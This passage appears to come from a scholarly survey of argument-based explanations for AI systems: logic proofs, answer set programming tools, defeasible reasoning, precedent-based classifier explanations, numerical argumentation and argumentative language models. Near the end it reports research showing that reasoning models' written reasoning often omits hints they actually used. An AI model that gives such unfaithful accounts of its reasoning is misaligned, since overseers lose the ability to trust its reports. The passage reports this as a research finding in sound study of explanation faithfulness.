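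Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, built a mock version of the tool and asked people to report a fraud with it. Everyone received the same recommendation. In the first experiment, with 717 people, the explanation covered the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation increased trust considerably, and which one people saw made little difference. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, adding advice on what else they could do had a small further effect.

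The later journal article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), adds that explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an argument for the recommendation is no better at winning trust, since a description of the procedure does about as well. The result also resembles the explanation effect in auditing. Because the recommendation never varied, the experiments cannot show whether people would have noticed a bad one.

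### Which measure should a designer believe?

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A rating shows whether people will tolerate an explanation, which matters because they can't benefit from one they don't open, but it doesn't show whether they understood it. Correct answers to new questions are better evidence of understanding, provided the explanation doesn't give away the answer, as Bob's closing sentence nearly did. Calibrated trust is the best measure for a system that is sometimes wrong, but an experiment can measure it only if the system gives enough wrong answers on both easy and hard questions.

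Another possible measure is which arguments people choose when they explain something themselves. *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* asked participants to pick arguments from a graph to explain another argument, and compared their choices with Fan and Toni's related admissible sets. This can show whether a formal definition matches how people explain. But the physicians' low ratings for exclusion-based arguments suggest that people do not always like to receive the kind of explanation they give.

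An earlier question is whether people agree with how a system calculates the statuses of arguments. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) describes an experiment in which 61 undergraduates judged arguments about buried treasure. Each attack claimed that the islander who made the other argument was untrustworthy. The students saw the arguments both as text and as a graph, and marked each one as accepted, rejected or undecided. The two best predictors of their judgements were grounded semantics and CF2, which treats a ring of three arguments much as it treats a conflict between two. This gives some support to the proposal to replace DeLP's conditions on argumentation lines with the grounded game, since users may find the resulting answers more natural. The experiment did not compare explanations, so it cannot show whether the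 graph helped the students reach their judgements.

None of these experiments showed people a full δ-explanation from a working reasoner and tested what they understood. The closest was a test of an older medical system by Grando and colleagues, which used an implementation of Dung's theory to explain unexpected reactions to treatment. Liedeker and colleagues report that clinicians compared it with a version that explained less, and in some situations preferred fewer explanations, and text to graphics. This test, too, measured preference. Tools for drawing argument graphs are often not tested with users. Nöllenburg, Pirker and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Extensions of Argumentation Frameworks as Layered Graphs*, place accepted, rejected and undecided arguments in separate layers to make extensions easier to understand, but their evaluation measures crossing arrows and computing time.

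The example of Bob's evening would make a good first test. One group could see all four trees, another could read the five-sentence version in plain English, and a third could see only the argument about the baby. Each group would say what the answer would be if the friend came alone. The trees and the five sentences contain the same arguments, so a difference between those two groups would come from the format. Comparing the third group with the others would show whether people need the defeated arguments. The third group would have to guess, because they would not have read that the show together with the friends is a reason to go.

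## How do argument graphs compare with other explanations of logical reasoning?

An argument graph is one of several ways to explain a conclusion that a system drew from facts and rules. A small knowledge base with one exception is enough to compare these explanations. Pip is a penguin and Ruby is a robin. Penguins and robins are birds, and all birds have wings. Birds normally fly, but penguins normally do not. A system should conclude that Pip and Ruby both have wings, that Ruby flies, and that Pip does not.

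### Proofs, minimal axiom sets and provenance

Nothing in the knowledge base counts against Pip having wings, so a proof can explain that conclusion completely:

1. Pip is a penguin (fact).
2. Penguins are birds (rule).
3. Pip is a bird (from 1 and 2).
4. Birds have wings (rule).
5. Pip has wings (from 3 and 4).

A reader can check the proof one step at a time. If lines 1, 2 and 4 are true, the conclusion must be true, whatever else the knowledge base contains.

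Ontologies are knowledge bases that define classes of things and how the classes relate. The standard way to explain a conclusion from an ontology is to list only the statements it depends on, which here are lines 1, 2 and 4. Ontology researchers call this list a "justification", but that could be confused with the word's ordinary sense or with the reason behind a rule, so "minimal axiom set" is a clearer name. *Defeasible Justification for KLM-Style Logic* (Chama, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a part of the knowledge base that entails the conclusion and has no smaller part that also entails it.

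Protégé, a program for editing ontologies, has computed these sets since 2008. They help users find errors by narrowing a large ontology down to the few statements that could be responsible for a wrong conclusion. But according to *Evonne* (2022), which describes a program for exploring proofs, it is often unclear why the conclusion follows from the set. A reader can easily supply the missing line 3 for Pip, but not the missing steps for a set of twenty statements with nested conditions. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) presents software that generates the intermediate steps, which users may need when the set is very large or the logic is more expressive.

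Database provenance records which stored facts an answer came from. The provenance of the answer that Pip has wings is the fact that Pip is a penguin. If a second source lists Pip as a bird, either fact is enough. In one notation, such alternatives are written as a sum, *p* + *b*, and facts that an answer needs together are written as a product, *p* × *b*. The sum *p* + *b* shows that Pip would still have wings in the database if someone deleted the penguin record. Provenance in this basic form guarantees that the recorded facts are enough to produce the answer, but it leaves out the rules, as do the causes that Bienvenu and colleagues use.

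### Answer set programming

None of these three methods has a place for exceptions. Answer set programming does allow them, and researchers have explained its results both with proofs and with arguments. A programmer describes a problem with rules, and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. A rule can have a condition of the form "not *p*", which holds when the program cannot derive *p*. Besides the facts about Pip and Ruby, the question of who flies needs these rules:

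- Penguins and robins are birds.
- A bird flies if it is not an exception.
- A penguin is an exception.

For simple programs like this one, a set of statements is an answer set if it passes the following test:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not *p*" where *p* is in the set.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows from what is left. The result must be the original set.

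One candidate set contains the two facts and the statements that Pip and Ruby are birds, that Pip is an exception, and that Ruby flies. Step 1 deletes the flying rule for Pip, because "Pip is an exception" is in the set. Step 2 turns the flying rule for Ruby into "if Ruby is a bird, Ruby flies". The remaining rules produce exactly the original set, so it is an answer set.

Some programs have several answer sets. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives an example in which a manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. The manager sells the donkey in one answer set, and it is a musician in the other.

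An answer set is a list of statements without reasons. In *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, Fandinno and Schulz (2018) point out that the obvious reply to "why is this a solution?", that it meets the definition of one, tells the user very little. The rules are readable, but as Čyras and colleagues argue, reasoning with symbols is not enough to make a system explainable.

### Explanation graphs in xclingo

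The program xclingo explains an answer set by building proofs of its statements. Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs*, define an explanation graph whose nodes are the statements in the answer set. It must meet three conditions:

1. Each statement has the label of a rule that produces it and whose conditions all hold. Arrows lead to the statement from the rule's positive conditions, meaning those without "not".
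2. No two statements have the same label.
3. The arrows never form a loop.

For Ruby, the arrows lead from "Ruby is a robin" to "Ruby is a bird" to "Ruby flies". The third condition rules out circular support, such as explaining that an animal flies because it has wings and that it has wings because it flies.

In *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023), Cabalar and Muñiz prove that every answer set has at least one explanation graph, and that xclingo's method can find all of these graphs and produces no others. They also prove that if a program has no "not" conditions and no rules with alternative conclusions, the graph gives an ordinary logical proof of each statement.

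A single answer set can have a very large number of explanation graphs. In one example, a captain and two riflemen stand on each of a row of hills. The riflemen fire at their captain's signal, and the next captain signals on hearing a shot from the previous hill. Either rifleman's shot is enough to explain the next signal. With ten hills, the answer set has 31 statements and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanation graphs. The current version of xclingo can compute one graph at a time, whereas the original always computed every derivation and could take minutes.

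The graph for Ruby omits the condition that she is not an exception because Cabalar and Muñiz deliberately leave out negative conditions. Suppose someone turns on a lamp, and a hundred steps later a user asks why it is on. An explanation with every negative condition might list all the ways nobody turned it off, when the user only wanted to know who turned it on.

This works well for the lamp, but xclingo cannot explain why Pip does not fly, because "Pip flies" is not in the answer set and so has no node. A programmer can get around this by adding a rule that produces a positive statement, such as "Pip is flightless". Cabalar and Muñiz do something similar in a program that treats people as single if it cannot prove that they are married. For Brad, who has divorced twice, xclingo prints "brad is single, as we couldn't prove (s)he is married".

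The same program shows how a correct proof can make a bad explanation. The program infers who is a person from the list of weddings. Without an instruction to hide that step, xclingo explains that Brad is single by citing his wedding to Angelina. The wedding is in the proof only because it establishes that Brad is a person, but the output makes the wedding look like the reason he is single. Hiding the step also reduces the number of explanations from 32 to one.

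Why-not provenance, a method inspired by databases, can explain why a statement is missing. Eiter and colleagues describe it as giving the changes to a program that would make a statement true or false. For "Pip flies", one such change is to delete the rule that penguins are exceptions. This identifies the rule that keeps Pip from flying, but the user has to work out how the rule does so.

### Attack trees

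Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, translate a program into arguments and attacks. Each "not *p*" becomes an assumption, and an argument is a derivation from facts and assumptions. An argument attacks another if it concludes *p* and the other assumes "not *p*". Two arguments matter for whether Pip flies:

- **A:** Pip is a penguin and therefore a bird. Assuming that Pip is not an exception, Pip flies.
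- **B:** Pip is a penguin, so Pip is an exception.

B attacks A's assumption. Nothing attacks B, because it has no assumptions. The only stable extension that matches the answer set therefore contains B but not A.

Like a dispute tree, an attack tree shows every attacker of an accepted argument but only one accepted attacker of a rejected one. It can also start from a rejected argument, unlike a dispute tree. The tree for A has A at the root and B below it, so it shows both the argument that Pip flies and why that argument fails.

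Schulz and Toni prove that the answer sets of a consistent program match the stable extensions of its argument graph, and that the accepted arguments in an attack tree form an admissible set. The tree for an accepted argument therefore contains a full defence of it, and the tree for a rejected argument contains an attacker that can be defended.

The advantage over xclingo is clearer in their medical example. A program recommends lenses implanted in the eye for Peter, who is shortsighted, but his doctor had planned laser surgery. The attack tree for the implanted lenses includes the three alternatives and a reason against each:

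| Alternative | Why the program rejects it |
|---|---|
| Laser surgery | Peter is a student, and the program assumes his parents are not rich, so he is short of money |
| Glasses | Peter likes sports, so he needs something practical |
| Contact lenses | Peter is afraid to touch his eyes |

Under xclingo's definition, the explanation would be that Peter is shortsighted, so he needs a corrective lens, so he should have an implanted one. That proof would fit glasses or contact lenses almost as well. The attack tree also shows the doctor an assumption worth checking, because Peter's parents may in fact be rich. (The program would then still have an answer set with implanted lenses, since corrective lenses and laser surgery each exclude the other, but it would have a second one with laser surgery.)

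Attack trees have limits too. The program has no argument that Ruby is a penguin, so there is no tree to explain why she is not one. If two arguments attack each other, as in the donkey example, the tree is infinite. Schulz and Toni therefore also define a flattened version that lists which statements support or attack which others, and is finite even when the tree is not. For a missing statement, it collects every tree, so the doctor would see all the reasons against laser surgery, not just one.

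The software for these explanations also handles fewer kinds of program than xclingo. According to Eiter and colleagues, it does not support choice rules, which let a program select among alternatives, or rules with alternative conclusions. Xclingo supports both kinds of rule.

Unlike DeLP's trees, neither kind of explanation records how the system found its answer. Eiter and colleagues observe that most explanation methods for answer set programming are post hoc, meaning they reconstruct the reasoning after the solver has finished. The theorems guarantee that the reconstruction is correct under the program's rules.

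### When an extra premise removes the conclusion

Minimal axiom sets rely on monotonicity, the property of classical logic that adding statements never removes a conclusion already entailed. Defeasible reasoning lacks this property. Suppose a knowledge base contains "Pip is a penguin", "penguins are birds", "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly". The first three statements together support the conclusion that Pip flies, and no smaller subset of them does, so they resemble a minimal axiom set. The system still rejects the conclusion because of the fourth statement.

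One remedy is to require a strong explanation, which is a set of statements from the knowledge base that supports the conclusion on its own and still supports it when any other statements from the knowledge base are added. The three statements about Pip fail this test. "Pip is a penguin" and "penguins normally do not fly" pass it for the conclusion that Pip does not fly, provided the system lets rules about penguins override rules about birds in general.

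This idea comes from *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka and colleagues, 2017). In classical logic, removing at least one statement from every minimal contradictory set restores consistency. Brewka and colleagues show that the same holds in any logic if a set counts as contradictory only when it stays inconsistent no matter which other statements from the knowledge base are added to it.

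Chama and colleagues take another route, for a form of defeasible reasoning called rational closure. It ranks defeasible rules by how exceptional they are. Their example treats the rule about wings as defeasible and adds a class of special penguins that normally fly:

| Rank | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 | Special penguins normally fly |
| 1 | Penguins normally do not fly |
| 0 | Birds normally fly; birds normally have wings |

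To build the ranking, the algorithm starts with all four rules and looks for classes that lead to a contradiction. Penguins would both fly and not fly, and so would special penguins, so the rules about those two classes move up. The algorithm then repeats the check with only those two rules. Special penguins still lead to a contradiction, so their rule moves up again.

To answer a question about a class, the algorithm discards the lowest ranks until that class no longer leads to a contradiction. It then treats the remaining defeasible rules as if they had no exceptions, so it can find minimal axiom sets in the classical way. For special penguins, it discards ranks 0 and 1, and the remaining rule implies that they fly.

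If all the rules were strict, there would be two minimal axiom sets for this conclusion. One contains only the rule that special penguins fly. The other contains the rules that special penguins are penguins, penguins are birds, and birds fly. Only the first set remains in the defeasible version, because the algorithm has discarded the rule that birds fly. This is the right result, since being a bird is not enough to explain why a special penguin flies.

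However, the surviving set leaves out the conflict. For ordinary penguins, the whole explanation is "penguins normally do not fly". A user who objects that penguins are birds cannot see that the algorithm discarded the rule about birds.

The omission matters more when the answer is unexpected. For example, rational closure does not support the conclusion that penguins normally have wings. The rule about wings has the same rank as the rule about flying, so the algorithm discards both, although nothing suggests that penguins lack wings. Because the conclusion does not follow, the algorithm returns no minimal axiom set, and the user gets no explanation. DeLP would conclude that Pip has wings, because the argument for wings has no counterargument.

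In *Graphical representations of KLM-style defeasible justifications for propositional logic*, Imrie (2026) proposes drawing such explanations as argument graphs. "KLM" refers to Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, who developed the underlying approach. Defeasible rules become assumptions, and the ranks become preferences between groups of them. The contrary of a rule such as "birds normally fly" is "a bird that does not fly", and an argument attacks the rule by deriving its contrary.

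Imrie considers whether special penguins have wings. There is an argument that they do, because they are penguins and therefore birds. But with all the rules in place, there are six attacks. Two derive a contradiction about flying, which in classical logic entails everything, so they attack every assumption, including the one about wings. Removing rank 0 leaves three attacks, and removing rank 1 leaves none. By then the rule about wings has also been removed, so the answer is "no".

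A graph of these attacks could show that a conflict about flying stops the system from concluding that the special penguins have wings, which the minimal axiom set does not show. A knowledge engineer could then decide whether to add a rule about penguins' wings or use a different form of reasoning. So far this is only a plan with a worked example. Imrie still has to prove that the new framework always gives the same answers as rational closure, and to define what a justification would be within it. Nobody has yet tested whether people would find the graphs easier to understand than text.

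### Choosing between them

DeLP would answer "no" to "does Pip fly?" if the designer ranked the rule about penguins above the one about birds. Its explanation would include the argument that Pip flies, with the penguin argument defeating it. The table compares this kind of explanation with the others:

| Method | Premises | Steps | Defeated objections | Reasons for a negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
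| Proof | yes | yes | no | only by proving the opposite |
| Minimal axiom set | yes | no | no | only if the opposite follows |
| Database provenance | facts only | no | no | no |
| xclingo graph | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attack tree | yes | yes | yes | yes, if there is an argument to reject |
| Minimal axiom set for rational closure | yes | no | no | only if the opposite follows |
| DeLP's trees | defeasible rules only | defeasible steps only | yes | yes, if there is an argument on either side |

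When nothing conflicts, a plain proof is a better explanation than an argument graph. In the original knowledge base, Pip's wings follow from a fact and two strict rules. DeLP's tree for this conclusion is a single node with an empty argument, while the five-line proof shows why Pip has wings. A long proof may need shortening. Eiter and colleagues cite recent work on explanations of answer sets in which grouping details helped people understand, and leaving details out reduced their mental effort.

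There is also no objection to the conclusion that Ruby flies, but it depends on a rule with exceptions, so a new fact could overturn it. A proof is still enough to explain the conclusion if it states the assumption that Ruby is not an exception. The solver s(CASP) prints such assumptions in its proofs with the words "there is no evidence that".

A proof from the rule about penguins correctly shows that Pip cannot fly, but it does not address the expectation that Pip can fly because birds do. The system can detect this case because it has already built the opposing argument. It could therefore show a proof by default and add the argument graph whenever there is a counterargument.

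## What can argument graphs explain when the system is a learned model?

DeLP's trees are faithful explanations, meaning that they show what produced the answer. A learned model, such as a neural network, computes its output using numbers learned in training rather than arguments. A separate method therefore usually constructs any argument graph for such a model post hoc.

Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of explainable AI, sort explanations based on argument graphs into three groups:

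- **Intrinsic:** the system itself reasons with arguments. One film recommender runs on DeLP, and it can show a user called Ana that it did not recommend *Hulk* because an argument against the film defeated the argument for it.
- **Complete post hoc:** the system does not use arguments, but an exact translation exists. For example, a graph can represent PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, with supports and attacks for the links' positive and negative effects on each score.
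- **Approximate post hoc:** the graph captures only part of how the system behaves. One method extracts rules from a group of neural networks and builds arguments from those rules.

Arioua's explanations of database answers are complete, so the graph's answer always matches the system's. Both methods the survey describes for explaining neural networks produce approximate graphs, whose answers may not match the network's. Such a graph may also contain a good argument for an output that the network produced for some other reason.

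### Attributions and counterfactuals

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan to someone with large debts. Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. LIME, a well-known method, varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It might show that the applicant's postcode mattered more than the debts. A counterfactual explanation works as it does for an argument graph, except that it changes the model's inputs. For example, the network might have approved the loan if the debts had been $5,000 lower.

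Attributions and counterfactuals answer questions that a justification does not. An attribution shows which inputs influenced the output. These may include an applicant's postcode, which a justification would probably never mention because no bank would offer it as a reason for refusing a loan. A counterfactual shows what would have to be different for the applicant to get the loan.

Neither method shows that the refusal was right. Čyras and colleagues observe that attributions resemble arguments, since they link inputs to an output by positive and negative relations. But a negative number next to "postcode" is not yet an argument, because it comes with no rule connecting postcodes to repayment for anyone to dispute.

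### Arguing from precedents

Lawyers often defend a decision by citing an earlier case. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) apply this idea to classifiers, which are learned models that sort inputs into categories. Their program treats the training data as a collection of decided cases and defends a new output by citing one of them. It must be given the outcome each feature tends to favour, but it doesn't need access to the classifier.

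Their main example is about the misuse of a trade secret:

| | Facts for the plaintiff | Facts for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | Defendant deceived the plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff won |
| Precedent 2 | Defendant bribed an employee | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant won |
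| New case | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff (predicted) |

The program cites precedent 1. An imaginary opponent objects that nobody deceived the plaintiff in the new case, and the program replies that bribery is also a dubious way to obtain a secret. The opponent then objects that the product can be reverse-engineered, and the program replies that the information in precedent 1 was also available by other means. When the opponent finally cites precedent 2, the program answers that, with those two substitutions, precedent 1 matches the new case exactly, so precedent 2 no longer counts against the program's argument. The exchange follows the rules of the grounded game.

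Some outputs need no substitutions. If the new case has every fact that helped the winning side in the precedent, and no additional facts against that side, the precedent supports the output without further assumptions.

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the program can defend any output for which it has a relevant precedent and a reply to each objection. The reply can be a bare assertion that a difference does not matter, so finding a defence is no evidence that the output is right. The defence does show the user which assumptions it requires. For example, someone who thinks bribery is less serious than deception has a specific reason to doubt a prediction whose defence assumes otherwise.

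This helps only if wrong predictions need more assumptions than right ones. Prakken and Ratsma tested this on data about telecom customers, where the classifier predicts who will cancel, and about applicants to master's programmes. The table gives the share of predictions that the program could defend without any assumptions:

| Data | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 telecom customers | 75.6% | 59.3% |
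| All 7,032 telecom customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| 500 applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% |

The need for an assumption was a useful warning of a wrong prediction for the applicants, but almost useless for the full set of telecom customers. Among the applicants, 31% of wrong predictions needed an assumption, compared with 5% of correct ones. A classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on customers who resemble people who did the opposite, and those people then serve as precedents for the mistake. For just over half of the telecom customers, the program could also have defended the opposite of what the customer did without needing an assumption. The average customer had about 77 equally good precedents, so the choice of which one to show was largely arbitrary.

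The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this approach. She argues that if an explanation system is less accurate than the model it explains, it may lead users away from correct predictions, and if it is just as accurate, nobody needs the original model. She therefore wants designers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their program makes no predictions and only constructs arguments for the ones it receives. This avoids Rudin's dilemma, but users should treat the arguments with caution because the program is designed to support whichever prediction it is given.

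### Graphs with numerical strengths

Learned models usually produce numbers, while DeLP and Dung's semantics can only accept a claim, reject it or leave it undecided. A quantitative bipolar argumentation graph can use the numbers directly. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments can raise and attacking arguments can lower.

One common way to calculate the result is called DF-QuAD. Suppose a claim has base score *b*, attackers with strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and supporters with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. DF-QuAD first combines each side:

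- Attack: *A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…
- Support: *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

A side with no arguments counts as 0. The claim's final strength is then:

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if support is at least as strong as attack
- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger

For example, let the claim "approve the loan" start at 0.5. The applicant's steady job supports it with strength 0.8. Large debts attack it with strength 0.6, and a missed payment with strength 0.25. The combined attack is 1 − (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.7. Support exceeds attack by 0.1, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, just enough to approve the loan if the threshold is 0.5. In a graph with several layers, the program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim.

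How much did each argument contribute to the 0.55? Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare four ways to measure this, three of which give different results here:

- **Removal:** delete the argument and see how much the final strength changes.
- **Shapley value:** add the arguments one at a time, and average the argument's effect over every possible order. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players.
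- **Gradient:** raise the argument's base score very slightly and measure how fast the final strength changes.

| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | +0.400 | +0.400 | +0.500 |
| Large debts | −0.225 | −0.263 | −0.375 |
| Missed payment | −0.050 | −0.088 | −0.200 |
| Total | +0.125 | +0.050 | −0.075 |

The fourth method deletes any arrows pointing to the argument before removing it, but this extra step makes no difference in this example. The arguments together raised the claim from 0.5 to 0.55, and only the Shapley values add up to that increase, apart from rounding. Removal makes the missed payment look minor because the debts already provide most of the attack. The gradient best predicts the effect of a small change to a score.

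The measures can disagree about whether an argument strengthens or weakens a claim. In an example from Kampik and colleagues, argument *e* supports one supporter and two attackers of a claim. Those three arguments start at 0, and the claim starts at 0.5. When *e* is at 0.5, the supporter and both attackers reach 0.5, and the two attackers combine to 0.75, so the claim falls to about 0.37. Removing *e* would return the claim to 0.5, so *e* seems to weaken it. But strengthening *e* raises the claim, and if *e* reached 1, both sides would be at full strength and the claim would again be at 0.5. Kampik and colleagues conclude that no measure can reflect both effects, so an explanation that gives a contribution should name the measure.

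A user may also want to know why the system's decision changed. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) uses a simpler calculation that adds the strengths of an argument's supporters to its starting strength and subtracts those of its attackers, with no upper limit. In one example, "buy" starts at 1 and "sell" at 5. A market condition of strength 1 supports buying and attacks selling, so buying ends at 2 and selling at 4, and the system sells.

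Three things then change. The market condition rises to 2. A new argument *e*, of strength 3, attacks selling. Another new argument *d*, of strength 1, attacks the market condition and supports *e*. Buying is now at 2 and selling at 0, so the system buys. Kampik and colleagues explain the switch in three ways:

- **Sufficient:** the rise in the market condition would have been enough by itself to end selling's lead, and so would the arrival of *e*.
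- **Necessary:** at least one of those two changes had to happen.
- **Counterfactual:** without *e*, selling would lead again by 4 to 2, even with the other changes in place. Undoing only the rise in the market condition would leave a tie.

A list of all three changes would include *d*, which did not contribute to the switch. These methods explain the calculation well, but they don't explain where the base scores come from. That becomes the main problem when a language model supplies the scores.

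### Language models that argue

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes ArgLLM, a method that uses a language model to build the graph and DF-QuAD to reach the verdict. The program prompts the model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, then for its confidence in each. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength from these, and the program labels the claim "true" if the result is above 0.5. A deeper version also prompts for arguments for and against each of the first two. The claim's starting strength can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.

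In the opening example of Freedman and colleagues' paper, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, gets a score of 0.85. The attacking argument, that the model has no access to precise historical records, gets 0.70. From a neutral start, the claim's final strength would be 0.575. The paper reports 0.75, which the formula gives only if the claim starts at about 0.71. In that case, the two arguments added only 0.04 to the strength the model had initially assigned to the claim.

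The starting score also makes a large difference to accuracy. The table compares ordinary prompting with a basic argumentative version, which has a neutral start and no extra training, and with an improved version:

| Test | Model | Ordinary prompting | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | GPT-4o | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| Six debate datasets | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
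| True, false or uncertain claims | Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Real-world claims (AVeriTeC) | Qwen3-8B | 45.4% | 40.6% | 46.0% |

In the 2024 paper's medical results, the improvement came entirely from starting with the model's own estimate. The debate results come from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026). Its improved method generates arguments from each debate speaker's point of view, scores arguments and arrows separately, and takes the claim's starting score from a second model built to choose between fixed options.

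With a neutral start, the improved method's accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as ordinary prompting. The second model scored 77.0% without arguments, so adding the graph produced a net gain of about 31 correct verdicts out of 2,186. The graph helped most when the second model was unsure. When that model was already confident, the graph corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last two rows. It keeps the neutral start but trains the part of the system that scores the arguments. The program compares the calculated verdict with the correct one and adjusts the scorer to reduce the error. (The AVeriTeC figures are balanced accuracy, which gives true, false and uncertain claims equal weight.) Models trained to answer directly did about as well, with best results of 65.9% on the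 first set of claims and 48.5% on AVeriTeC. So a system can compute its verdict from arguments without losing much accuracy, but it needs more than simple prompting.

### What the graph leaves unexplained

An ArgLLM verdict is faithful to its graph because a formula calculates it from only the graph's arguments and their scores, and anyone who has these can repeat the calculation. But the graph does not show why the model produced these arguments and not others, or why it gave one of them a score of 0.85, because those steps take place inside the neural network. The model might give high scores to arguments for claims it was already likely to accept, in which case the graph would mostly repeat a judgement already made inside the network.

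The scores also depend on how the program obtains them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares four ways to measure a model's confidence in its arguments, across 36 combinations of models, datasets and settings. Asking the model directly is convenient and worked better than the three more elaborate methods, but the resulting scores are the model's own reports about itself.

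Training can make the scores lead to more accurate verdicts but make them worse measures of argument quality. Freedman and colleagues checked whether their scorers ranked arguments from strong to weak as expected. Agreement with the expected order was 0.88 for the untrained model, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.71 for the scorer that reached 67.7% accuracy. Extra training on rankings and consistency raised agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on the same claims fell to 58.4%. A user who reads the most accurate scorer's numbers as the quality of each argument may therefore misunderstand the explanation, even though the verdict follows exactly from those numbers.

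DeLP does not explain where its rules came from either, and neither did MYCIN in the tetracycline example. But a person wrote each of those rules, so a user can at least ask that person or look for evidence. The language model generates new arguments for each claim, and the user has no author to ask about them.

It also matters whether the formula or the language model makes the final decision. In one test, Han and colleagues gave a language model the whole debate graph, with all its scores, and let it decide. It was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% when the formula decided from the same graph. Letting the formula decide was also more faithful.

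Their second method, for checking facts against web pages, leaves the decision to the language model. In one example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline describes a burn, but its article attributes the tear to vomiting. The program scores the article's text as more credible, so the text attacks the headline, and the grounded procedure rejects it. The language model then reads all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the accepted items, and correctly answers "no".

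The graph may well have helped, since the model had answered "yes" without it. But the model could have ignored the list, so the graph is not a faithful explanation of the answer. In most cases the graph could not have explained much, because the grounded procedure accepted all ten pieces of evidence for a question in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

A graph drawn from a model's written rationale is less directly connected to the answer. To prepare the argument maps described earlier, Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to turn existing written explanations into statements and arrows. The answers already existed, so changing a map would not change the answer. Such a map can help readers find a mistake, as it did on verbal tasks, but the conversion may misrepresent the text, and the text may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

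There is good evidence for the second problem. Freedman and colleagues cite several studies of it, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, who added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a model used the hint to reach its answer. The model's written reasoning often left the hint out, and in many settings mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Even a carefully drawn argument map of that reasoning would leave the hint out.

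### Is it enough that people can check and contest the reasons?

One reply is that a justification can be useful without being faithful. People can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it. Similarly, a judge could examine the argument from precedent in the trade secrets case and decide whether bribery is comparable to deception without knowing anything about the classifier.

Justifying a conclusion with an argument graph works best when readers can verify the premises and would notice a missing objection. An unmentioned fact can defeat an argument about a loan or a lawsuit, but not a proof. A reader who relies on the system for both reasons and objections is therefore in a weaker position than someone checking a proof.

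Freedman and colleagues want users to be able to contest a verdict as well as check it, and they define two conditions for this. Raising the score of an argument for the claim must not lower the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument against the claim must not increase it. The same must hold when a user adds an argument. They prove that DF-QuAD meets both conditions for ArgLLM's graphs. In one example, the model wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

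DeLP lacks a guarantee of this kind. In the surfing competition, giving safety more weight led to the safety objection being defeated. ArgLLM avoids such surprises partly because its graphs are trees, so each argument has only one path to the claim. In Kampik and colleagues' example, the argument *e* has three paths to the claim, two that hurt it and one that helps it, so there is no single direction in which a change to *e* should move the claim.

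However, the guarantee covers only the direction of a change, not whether the change is right. From a neutral start, raising the attacking argument about Kepler from 0.70 to 0.90 would lower the claim to 0.475 and turn "true" into "false". The formula would respond the same way whether the change came from a historian with new evidence or a biased user, so somebody still has to judge the objection. Correcting one graph also doesn't affect the next claim, because the model generates new arguments for it. Han and colleagues mention a system called ArgEval that builds reusable graphs from policy documents, which could let a correction carry over to later cases.

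Contesting the reasons in a post hoc justification does not change the output. Suppose the bank's network refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but a separate program cited the applicant's debts as the reason. If the applicant proved that the debts were a clerical error, the network might still refuse the loan. The bank could also review thousands of such justifications without discovering that its network discriminates by district.

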